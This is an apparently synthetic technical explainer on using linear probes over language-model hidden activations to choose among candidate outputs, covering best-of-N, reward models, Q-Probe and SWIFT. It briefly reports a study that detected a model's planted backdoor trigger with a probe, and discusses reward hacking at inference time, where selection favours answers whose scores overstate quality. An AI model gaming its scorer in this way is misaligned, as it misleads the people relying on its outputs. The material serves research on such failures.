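# Using linear probes on hidden activations to guide language model decoding

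## Hidden activations, linear probes and choosing among candidate texts

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, for every piece of text it handles. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one of those lists into a score by taking a weighted sum. Depending on the probe's training examples, the score may estimate whether an answer is correct, whether it is factual, or how much a person would like it. In probe-guided decoding, the model produces several possible continuations, the probe scores each one from the model's hidden activations, and the decoder (the program that turns the model's probabilities into text) keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights do not change. More commonly, a second language model, often with billions of parameters, grades the continuations. Much of the interest in probes comes from how much less computation they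 need.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show how a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model replaces each number with a vector, a list of numbers set during training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may at first represent both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the text.

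Layers add to these vectors and do not replace them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

where h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ. Followed back to the start, h(ℓ) is the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have written. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers, as Schmitt-Ulms notes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*.

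After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the latest token's activation into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, then the model repeats the computation for the next token.

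### The linear probe

A probe taps the residual stream before the text is finished with it. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

logit = w·h + b

probability = σ(logit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. For Qwen3-8B, the probe has 4,097 parameters.

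To fit a probe, a researcher runs the language model over a set of texts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and attaches a label to each, say 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the probe's probabilities match the labels, with a penalty of −log p on each positive example and −log(1 − p) on each negative one. This is logistic regression, and the language model stays frozen. If the label is a quantity rather than a yes or no, the researcher drops the sigmoid and fits a linear regression. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher can also skip the optimiser and set w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones.

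Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they studied what each layer of a network contributes. Language researchers then used probes to test whether activations contain information such as parts of speech. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's accuracy depends on the kind of probe and the dataset used for probing, as well as on the model.

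Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a weighted sum can be enough to read a feature from a deep, nonlinear network because the transformer itself reads the residual stream through linear maps, including the unembedding, and any feature such a map can decode must lie along the same directions in every context. They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage, which removes the pressure to make features linearly decodable. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe also succeeded in the training runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

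The theorem assumes linear decodability, so it does not guarantee that something as abstract as "this solution will turn out correct" has its own direction. We need experiments to find out whether it does. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the general idea that models represent concepts as directions, and treat the idea as a useful approximation in some settings.

A probe may also read a signal that the model does not use. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label. One check, from Hewitt and Liang in 2019, is to refit the probe on random labels and see how far its accuracy falls. The model need not use the signal for the probe to help choose among texts, since the score only has to predict the label, but accidental correlations still matter a good deal. If long answers were more often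 right in the training data, for example, the probe may have learned to detect length. A decoder that always picks the highest-scoring text would then favor long answers, even on tasks where length is unrelated to correctness.

### Sampling, best-of-N and beam search

Choosing among texts requires several candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it yields only one text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give different texts. A temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes two common ways to exclude unlikely tokens: keeping only the k most probable (top-k), or keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p (top-p).

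Best-of-N is the simplest selection method. The model samples N complete answers to the same prompt, a scorer scores each one, and the decoder returns the highest-scoring answer. The answers do not depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity can generate them in parallel. Returns diminish as N grows, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, while each additional answer takes about as much compute as the last.

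A scorer can only select a correct answer if one is among the candidates. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, is therefore the highest accuracy a scorer can reach. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The accuracy of a real selector can level off far below coverage.

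Classic beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones at each step. This lets it find good continuations that begin with an unlikely word, which greedy decoding would miss. A probe or any other scorer can replace the model's own probabilities in the ranking, but the search requires more scoring. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a search that keeps B texts over D steps needs about B × D scores, so a width of 4 and a depth of 10 require about 40.

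As a toy example, suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and a probe for factual accuracy has weights w = (2, −1) and constant b = −0.5. The model has sampled three sentences about the capital of Australia.

| Candidate | Activation h | Logit 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Canberra | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Melbourne | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.55 |

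The decoder returns the Canberra sentence. The constant shifts all three logits by the same amount and the sigmoid preserves their order, so the weights alone settle the choice. (Some systems draw a candidate at random, with chances that rise with the score, instead of always taking the top one.)

### Reward models and what they cost

Best-of-N usually scores candidates with a reward model. To build one, developers take a trained language model and replace the layer that maps to the vocabulary with a small linear layer that turns the text's last hidden state into one number. A reward model is therefore a linear readout, like a probe, but developers usually train the underlying weights too. It also has to process every candidate from scratch, whereas a probe uses activations that the generating model has already computed.

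Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring text a σ(1), or 73%, probability of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences, and a researcher can fit a linear probe with the same loss. Raw scores therefore mean little across prompts, and a 3 on one question does not indicate a better answer than a 2 on another. This is not a problem for best-of-N,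 because all its candidates answer the same prompt.

Some reward models for reasoning tasks are trained on whether reasoning is correct. In the version Lambert follows, an outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares six open reward models with its own linear probe. The six models had 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 160,000 to 1.5 million answers. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had about 270,000 parameters and was trained on 48,000 answers per dataset. The comparison slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because a reward model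 can grade text from any source, while a probe works only on the model that supplied its training activations.

Running a reward model takes less computing time than generating the answer, because it needs a single pass over the full text, while generation needs a step for every token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Scoring still takes up a large part of the total computing time when the reward model is as big as the generator, or when the answers contain long chains of reasoning (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). A probe adds almost no computing time. In *PAIR* (2026), a system that scores every step of an AI agent's work during training, two probes did in a few seconds of computing what would take a language model acting as judge about 2.8 GPU-hours. That comparison uses a training workload and a judge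 that needs a lot of computing time, so the gap between a probe and a small reward model would be narrower.

### Measuring a scorer

Pairwise accuracy is how often a scorer gives the better of two answers the higher score. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5.

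A probe can have a high AUC and still be useless for best-of-N if researchers compute the AUC over many questions at once. For example, an easy question might have nine correct answers out of ten, and a hard one only one out of ten. A probe that only recognises which question is easy might give every answer to that question the same high score and every answer to the hard question the same low score. Its AUC over the twenty answers would be 0.90, but best-of-N has to choose among answers to the same question, and the probe scores those equally.

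A very high AUC can also reflect an easy problem. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. A direction found with the difference-of-averages shortcut identified the triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

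### Reading activations and changing them

Activation steering uses the same kind of direction for a different purpose. It adds a vector to the activation while the model is writing,

new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength and v can be the weight vector of a probe. The model computes onward from the altered activation and so writes something else. Selection leaves the activations alone and only decides which output to keep.

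In the toy example, steering by adding half of w to the Sydney sentence's activation changes it to (1.5, 0.5) and raises its logit to 2.0, above Canberra's, but the sentence still names Sydney. Steering can always raise a probe's score, though the text that follows may not improve. Barez and colleagues describe steering as effective but brittle, since a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another. However, steering needs only one run of the model and can produce text that the model would hardly ever have sampled. Selection requires several candidates and is limited by their coverage, but it returns text that the model generated without any change to its activations.

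A probe can score a single token, a segment such as a sentence, or a whole answer. Scoring small units makes it possible to correct a mistake before it affects the rest of the answer, but each score is then based on very little text. The model must also process each candidate token to produce its activation, so trying ten next tokens takes ten extra computations for one step. Scoring whole answers lets the probe use the full text, but the model has to finish writing all N candidates first.

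All of this requires access to the model's internals, which text-only services don't provide, so most of the experiments use models with public weights. Even for those models, fast serving programs such as vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, long did not expose activations, and people who wanted them had to patch the code or use slower tools. vLLM has had built-in extraction since version 0.18.0. The first release saved activations only for the prompt, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation now lists an option to include the generated tokens, which a selector has to score. IBM's plug-in for vLLM, presented by Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *vLLM Hook v1*, has a passive mode that records activations and an active mode that alters them, and either adds only a small overhead to decoding. Saved activations can take up a lot of space. According to Schmitt-Ulms, those from four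 layers of Qwen3-8B over 8,000 tokens take up 268 megabytes. A probe that reads one token at one layer needs only about 8 kilobytes.

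## Q-Probe: picking one of many finished answers

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) is an early and fairly complete account of using a linear probe to choose among whole answers. It contains a sampling rule, a theorem about the rule, several ways to train the probe, and tests on programming, arithmetic and chat. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where Q is the expected reward of an action in a given situation. Here the prompt is the situation and a complete answer is the action. The tests used language models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models do far better on the same benchmarks, so the scores below are only useful for comparison with one another.

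### The sampling rule

The language model writes k answers to a prompt, independently of one another (k is the N of best-of-N). For each answer, the system saves one activation that the model computed from the prompt and answer together. Li and colleagues call this an embedding and, for their main tests, take it from layer 26. The probe turns each embedding into a score Q. The decoder then draws one of the k answers at random, with probabilities from a softmax over the scores:

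P(answer i) = exp(Qᵢ/β) / [exp(Q₁/β) + … + exp(Qₖ/β)]

The temperature β controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring answers. With three answers that score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, the probabilities are as follows:

| β | Answer scoring 0.30 | Answer scoring 0.25 | Answer scoring 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. Li and colleagues mostly used k = 48 candidates and β = 0.1. With many candidates, this β favors the top answer less strongly than it might seem. If one answer scores 0.5 and the other 47 each score 0.2, the decoder returns the top answer only 30% of the time.

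Training the probe takes a few seconds, while even a light form of fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights) takes several hours. But using the probe takes more computation, because the model has to write 48 answers to every prompt, where a fine-tuned model would write one.

### What happens as the number of answers grows

The theorem gives a reason for drawing at random instead of always taking the top score. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions π and p₀ over possible answers,

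KL(π‖p₀) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / p₀(a)]

where the sum runs over all answers a. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as π puts more of its probability on answers that are rare under p₀.

Let p₀ be the language model's own distribution over answers to a prompt, and π the distribution of what the decoder returns. As k goes to infinity, π approaches

π*(a) = p₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

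where Z is the average of exp(Q/β) over answers drawn from the model. Of all possible distributions, π* has the highest value of

(average Q under π) − β · KL(π‖p₀)

So the decoder strikes the best available balance between a high probe score and staying close to the original model, and β controls how much each counts. Developers who fine-tune a model on human feedback change its weights, but they usually pursue the same objective with a reward model in place of Q, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

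By the law of large numbers, as k grows, the fraction of the k samples that are answer a tends to p₀(a), and the average of exp(Q/β) over the samples tends to Z. Substituting these limits into the softmax gives π*. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

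Suppose the model can write only the three answers in the table, each with probability 1/3, and β is 0.1. Leaving the model alone gives an average score of 0.217 and a divergence of zero, so the objective is 0.217. Always returning the top answer raises the average score to 0.300 but also raises the divergence to log 3, about 1.10, so the objective falls to 0.190. The softmax weights 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 give an average score of 0.267 and a divergence of 0.214, so the objective is 0.246.

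Real systems use a finite k. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which analyses the same sampling rule, shows that the gap to π*, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In the three-answer example, the gap is below 0.01 at k = 48. But if we know only that scores lie between 0 and 1, then with β = 0.1 the paper's bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 only with about 55,000 samples. That is the worst case, where a few very rare answers have very high scores and a sample of 48 will usually miss them. The theorem describes the limit as k grows, so 48 samples may or may not get close to π*.

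A larger limitation is that Q is only the probe's score. If the probe gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, such answers will be more common under π* than under the original model, and a larger k will bring the decoder closer to π*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Likewise, an answer can rank first in a large group because its score overstates its quality. The paper proves, under some assumptions about the scores, that as N grows, the true quality of best-of-N output either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once.

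Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a reversal when a conventional reward model chose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which mixes reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary answers, and subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer whose hidden states it predicted poorly. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. Raising β is a cruder protection that makes the decoder rely less on the top score.

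### Four losses for one probe

Li and colleagues had the model write many answers to each programming or arithmetic training prompt and gave each answer a reward r of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They trained probes on these data with three losses, using the same kind of embedding as input each time.

Squared error, (Q − r)², fits the score Q to the reward r by linear regression. Cross-entropy fits σ(Q) to the reward, which makes the probe a logistic regression on correctness. Both losses penalise each answer independently of the other answers to its prompt.

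The policy-gradient loss trains the probe on the selection itself ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions). Take a group of k answers to one prompt, and let ρᵢ be the softmax probability of returning answer i. The loss for the group is

−(r₁ρ₁ + r₂ρ₂ + … + rₖρₖ)

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the negative of the probability that the decoder returns a correct answer. Li and colleagues derive it through importance weighting. The training answers come from the unmodified model, but the goal is a high reward on the answers that selection returns. Each training answer therefore needs a weight of π(a)/p₀(a), its probability after selection divided by its probability before. Nobody can compute that ratio exactly for a long text, but k times ρ approximates it, and the approximation becomes exact as k goes to infinity.

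The gradient shows how this differs from fitting each answer alone. Training pushes the score of answer i in proportion to

ρᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) / β

where r̄ is the probability of returning a correct answer. Suppose that only the second answer in the example is correct, so r̄ is 0.35. The pushes on the three scores are then −2.00, +2.27 and −0.27. The wrong answer that currently leads gets a strong push down, while the wrong answer in last place gets a weak one because the decoder would rarely return it anyway. The pushes also add up to zero. Raising every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the softmax unchanged, so the probe gains nothing by recognising that a prompt is easy. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every push is zero and the prompt has no influence on the probe.

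Human preference data consist of pairs of answers with no absolute reward, so Li and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss, commonly used to train reward models, with Q as the score. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels here too. They also derived a direct policy loss for preference pairs but did not find it useful in practice.

### Programming and arithmetic

The main test used Code-LLaMA-7B, an open model for programming. The training data came from 464 problems in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with test cases. A program received a reward only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Li and colleagues then measured accuracy on 500 other MBPP problems and on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a similar benchmark not used for training.

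| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct programs | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Model prompted to judge its 48 samples | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, 48 samples | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Q-Probe, squared error | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Q-Probe, cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
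| Q-Probe, policy gradient | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Q-Probe, policy gradient, with five solved examples | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Coverage at 48 samples | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The policy-gradient probe gains 17 points on MBPP over a single random sample, the comparison used in the paper's introduction. Greedy decoding is a more demanding baseline because it also generates only one answer per problem but scores 0.38. Against greedy decoding, the policy-gradient probe gains 8 points, the cross-entropy probe gains 2, and the squared-error probe gains nothing despite using 48 times as many answers. The fine-tuned model in the table scored 0.42 with only one answer per problem, so it needed much less computation at the time of use.

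Coverage is the highest score the probe could reach by picking among the candidates. On MBPP, where coverage was 0.76, the policy-gradient probe closed a little over a third of the gap between a random pick and that ceiling. On HumanEval, it closed about a fifth. The gain from adding solved examples to the prompt suggests that the benefits of better candidates and better selection can add up.

A probe with about 4,000 weights beat a reward model that Li and colleagues built by fine-tuning the same network with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices. The small training set may explain this, since 464 problems is very little data for a conventional reward model. The comparison also varied several things at once. The reward model read the last layer and always returned the top-scoring answer, whereas the probes sampled answers from a softmax. The result is decent evidence for probes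 when labelled problems are scarce, but little evidence about how they compare with a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

On GSM8K, with 7,473 training problems, the same model scored 0.25 with one sample and 0.29 with greedy decoding. The probes reached 0.36 when trained with squared error, 0.43 with cross-entropy and 0.45 with the policy-gradient loss. Coverage was 0.80. The policy-gradient loss was again the best, but its lead over cross-entropy shrank to 2 points.

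The GSM8K results lack an important baseline, which is a majority vote among the samples. Voting is possible when answers are short enough to compare, and it needs neither a probe nor labels. It is uncertain how much a probe would add to it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the two methods on factual questions, with 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, against 77.1% for voting, and coverage was 87.9%. On NQ-open, which consists of questions that people typed into a search engine, the probe gave 45.8% and voting gave 49.2%. This objection applies less to Q-Probe's programming results, because voting is harder when two correct programs rarely have the same text.

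Li and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5, whose activations they could not access because OpenAI offered the model only through a text service. Instead, they passed its programs through CodeLlama-70b-Python and trained the probe on that model's embeddings. On MBPP, a single sample from GPT-3.5 and greedy decoding both scored 0.65, while the probes reached 0.68 or 0.69. On HumanEval, greedy decoding scored 0.59 and the cross-entropy probe 0.64, but the policy-gradient probe, which did best in other experiments, scored only 0.58. A linear probe on OpenAI's own text embeddings improved on a single sample by at most one point on MBPP and not at all on HumanEval. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 left less room for improvement and that another model's embeddings contain less of the needed information. Using CodeLlama also gives up most of the saving in compute, since a model with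 70 billion parameters has to process every candidate, much as a reward model would.

### Human preferences

The preference test started from LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. The probe was trained on about 40,000 pairs of answers, a fifth of the data the competing methods used. For each test prompt the model generated 48 answers, and this time the decoder returned the one with the highest score. GPT-4 then compared that answer with the one people had preferred in the dataset. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer.

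The competing methods all change the model's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. KTO, introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), needs only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. Offline PPO, a simplified form of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, here learns from a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one.

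| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.9% |
| Offline PPO | 44.1% |
| DPO | 45.0% |
| Q-Probe | 50.1% |
| KTO | 51.5% |
| KTO followed by Q-Probe | 55.0% |
| Coverage at 48 samples | 91.6% |

Q-Probe beat offline PPO and DPO by 5 to 6 points and scored slightly below KTO. Applied to the KTO model, it added another 3.5 points, so selection can still help after fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came by about k = 5, with slow gains after that, so the method can get most of its benefit with much less compute than k = 48 requires.

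The competing methods were not strong at this size, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose experimental setup Li and colleagues followed, found that preference training gave almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The differences between methods became statistically significant only from 13 billion. The 91.6% coverage may also be too high, because it counts a prompt as solved if GPT-4 preferred any one of 48 answers, which gives an inconsistent judge 48 chances to prefer an answer by mistake.

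### Ranking prompts and ranking answers

Li and colleagues also varied k on MBPP, keeping β at 0.1. With the policy-gradient probe, accuracy kept rising as k grew, although the gains were starting to shrink. With the squared-error and cross-entropy probes, accuracy fell slightly, even though generating the additional answers took more compute.

The Q-Probe paper's explanation is that squared error and cross-entropy lead the probe to use much of its capacity to tell hard prompts from easy ones. In the earlier example of a model that solves one problem nine times in ten and another once in ten, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every answer has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the probe learns to recognise the two problems, and outputs 0.9 for every answer to the easy one and 0.1 for every answer to the hard one, the error drops to 0.09 and cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. But the probe still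 can't help choose between answers to the same problem. The policy-gradient loss is the same for both probes, because both make the decoder choose at random.

This matters a lot for a linear probe because it has a single set of weights for everything it has to detect, and whatever it uses to recognise easy prompts doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the KL objective, which is that the optimal distribution over answers doesn't change if you add to the reward a quantity that depends only on the prompt.

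As evidence, Li and colleagues plotted each training prompt's average probe score over 200 answers against the model's success rate on that prompt. The scores rose more steeply with the success rate for the squared-error and cross-entropy probes than for the policy-gradient probe. That fits the explanation, but they offer the plot only as intuition. They do not report the direct test, which is how often each probe ranked a correct program above a wrong one for the same problem.

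Wasted capacity can't fully explain the decline in accuracy either. If a probe's scores were pure noise within each prompt, the decoder would pick at random, and random picks on MBPP are right 29% of the time for any k. For accuracy to decline, the highest scores have to go disproportionately to wrong programs, which is the winner's curse again. A probe with a weak signal within each prompt is more susceptible to it.

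The policy-gradient probe's lead may also come partly from the scale of its scores. Squared error fits Q to rewards between 0 and 1, where a β of 0.1 gives high scores only a mild advantage. The policy-gradient loss includes β, so training can spread the scores out until the draw strongly favors high-scoring answers. Li and colleagues report one β for all three losses, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain if each probe had its own β.

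Other ways of scoring answers have the same weakness. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had nine open models rate their own answers and used the ratings to weight a majority vote. Yes-or-no ratings were the best calibrated, meaning they matched actual accuracy most closely, but they put a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question only 52.2% of the time. The probability that the model gave to "yes" was less well calibrated but got 62.3% of these comparisons right. With ten answers per question, votes weighted by the yes-or-no ratings needed 10% fewer samples to match a plain vote, and votes weighted by the probabilities needed 46% fewer.

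*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores based on how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, using five models. In all 20 combinations, the score separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the separation within a question was close to chance.

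Knowing that a question is hard is useful for deciding how many answers to sample. Zhou and colleagues found that information about difficulty appears early in an answer, while weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They used certainty at the start to set the number of samples and certainty at the end to weight the votes. This gave 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 answers, and used about 18% as many tokens. Q-Probe draws the same number of answers for every prompt, so it can't use a difficulty signal this way.

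Later work has also trained probes by comparing answers to the same prompt. *HSRM* (2026), a reward model that takes hidden states as input, uses the pairwise loss on correctness labels. For each problem, it averages log(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋))) over all pairs of a correct answer with score s₊ and a wrong one with score s₋. The loss does not compare correct answers with each other, and problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong have no effect, as under the policy-gradient loss.

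Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents a probe from using difficulty as a shortcut, but other shortcuts remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a correctness probe on 237 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to one question, before either answer had stated its result. The probe picked the right answer in 71% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 76% in the 185 pairs where the wrong answer went on to state its result sooner, but only 52% in the other 52. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same stretch of text picked the right answer in 76% of all pairs, so the probe seems to have mostly detected how close each answer was to finishing.

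## SWIFT: a reward for every token, read from every layer

Whereas Q-Probe scores an answer from a single activation, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) uses the activations of every token in the answer at every layer, and learns which tokens should count most. *Reward Inside the Model* (Guo, Wu and Yu, 2025) first presented the method as ELHSR at a workshop on AI for mathematics, and the expanded paper, *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo and colleagues), renamed it SWIFT.

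They had two objections to earlier methods. A single token's activation may not capture an error made elsewhere in the reasoning, and scoring step by step requires someone to decide where each step begins and ends. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier told correct from incorrect solutions to competition problems about 80% of the time at every layer, which suggested that a linear reader would be enough. (Some of that 80% may come from recognising easy problems, since the classifier saw solutions to many different ones.)

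### Two numbers for every token

For each token t, SWIFT joins the activations from all L layers end to end into one long vector:

hₜ = [hₜ(1); hₜ(2); …; hₜ(L)]

A linear map then turns this vector into two numbers, a reward and a gate. The gate also goes through a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1:

rₜ = w_r · hₜ + b_r

gₜ = σ(w_g · hₜ + b_g)

The score of an answer with T tokens is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

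R = (g₁r₁ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + … + g_T)

The decoder returns the answer with the highest R. Here is a made-up answer with three tokens:

| Token | Gate before sigmoid | Gate g | Reward r | g × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | −3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.19 |
| "x=" | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "7" | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | −1.76 |
| Sum | | 1.43 | | −1.07 |

The score is −1.07 / 1.43 = −0.75, which the sigmoid converts to a 32% probability of being correct. A plain average of the three rewards would be 1, which converts to 73%. The gated score falls below 50% because the gates give the opening word almost no weight.

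If all the gates were equal, SWIFT would be an ordinary linear probe on the average activation h̄, because the average of w_r · hₜ + b_r over the tokens is w_r · h̄ + b_r. The gates make it useful to score each token separately, and they make R a nonlinear function of the activations. Removing them lowered SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 57.5% to 54.8%.

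Guo and colleagues label each complete answer 1 or 0, rather than labeling individual tokens, and train both linear maps with cross-entropy on σ(R). Training therefore sets token rewards to whatever values help predict the whole answer's label, so a low reward doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning went wrong at that token.

For each token, SWIFT reads the output of all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the input to the first layer, which makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 135,168 numbers. The reward and the gate each need one weight per number and a constant, so SWIFT has 2 × 135,168 + 2 = 270,338 parameters. That is 66 times as many as a probe on one layer, but less than 0.005% of the size of the smallest reward model in the comparison.

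### What gets a high or low score

Guo and colleagues published nine scored answers in which they marked the tokens with the highest and lowest values of g × r. The marked tokens are often numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer", or the marker that ends the model's turn.

One question is about a 200 GB download at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, a 20-minute restart forces the download to begin again, so the total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Llama-3.1-8B counted only the remaining 60% after the restart, then incorrectly added 40, 20 and 60 to get 100. The "100" in that sum has a value of −10.55 and the end marker −18.69, while the marked tokens before the sum lie between −2 and 1. The end marker's activation can include information from the whole answer through attention, so in cases like this SWIFT works much like a probe on the last token.

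Some of the signal may reflect the format of the answer. Another wrong answer, to a multiple-choice question about arranging coloured cones, makes several confused calculations and stops at 5184 without choosing a letter. Its end marker has a value of −73.29. The prompt for that dataset warns that an answer without a boxed letter counts as wrong, so a missing letter is a good predictor of the label. It is also much easier to detect than a mathematical error, and there is no particular reason to expect a general-purpose reward model to penalise it so heavily.

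### The cost of scoring

SWIFT needs about 270,000 multiplications per token, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion. In tests by Guo and colleagues, SWIFT used orders of magnitude less computing time and arithmetic per answer.

These savings depend on the activations already being available. At two bytes per number, the activations take up 270 kilobytes for one token and 135 megabytes for an answer of 500 tokens. Storing them for 48,000 training answers of that length would take about 6.5 terabytes. The public code release, *SWIFT* (2026), therefore has a memory-saving option that runs each training answer through the language model again. The scoring script takes finished texts and the name of the generator as input, so it appears to rerun the model too. Another pass through an 8-billion-parameter generator takes about as much computation as running a reward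 model of that size.

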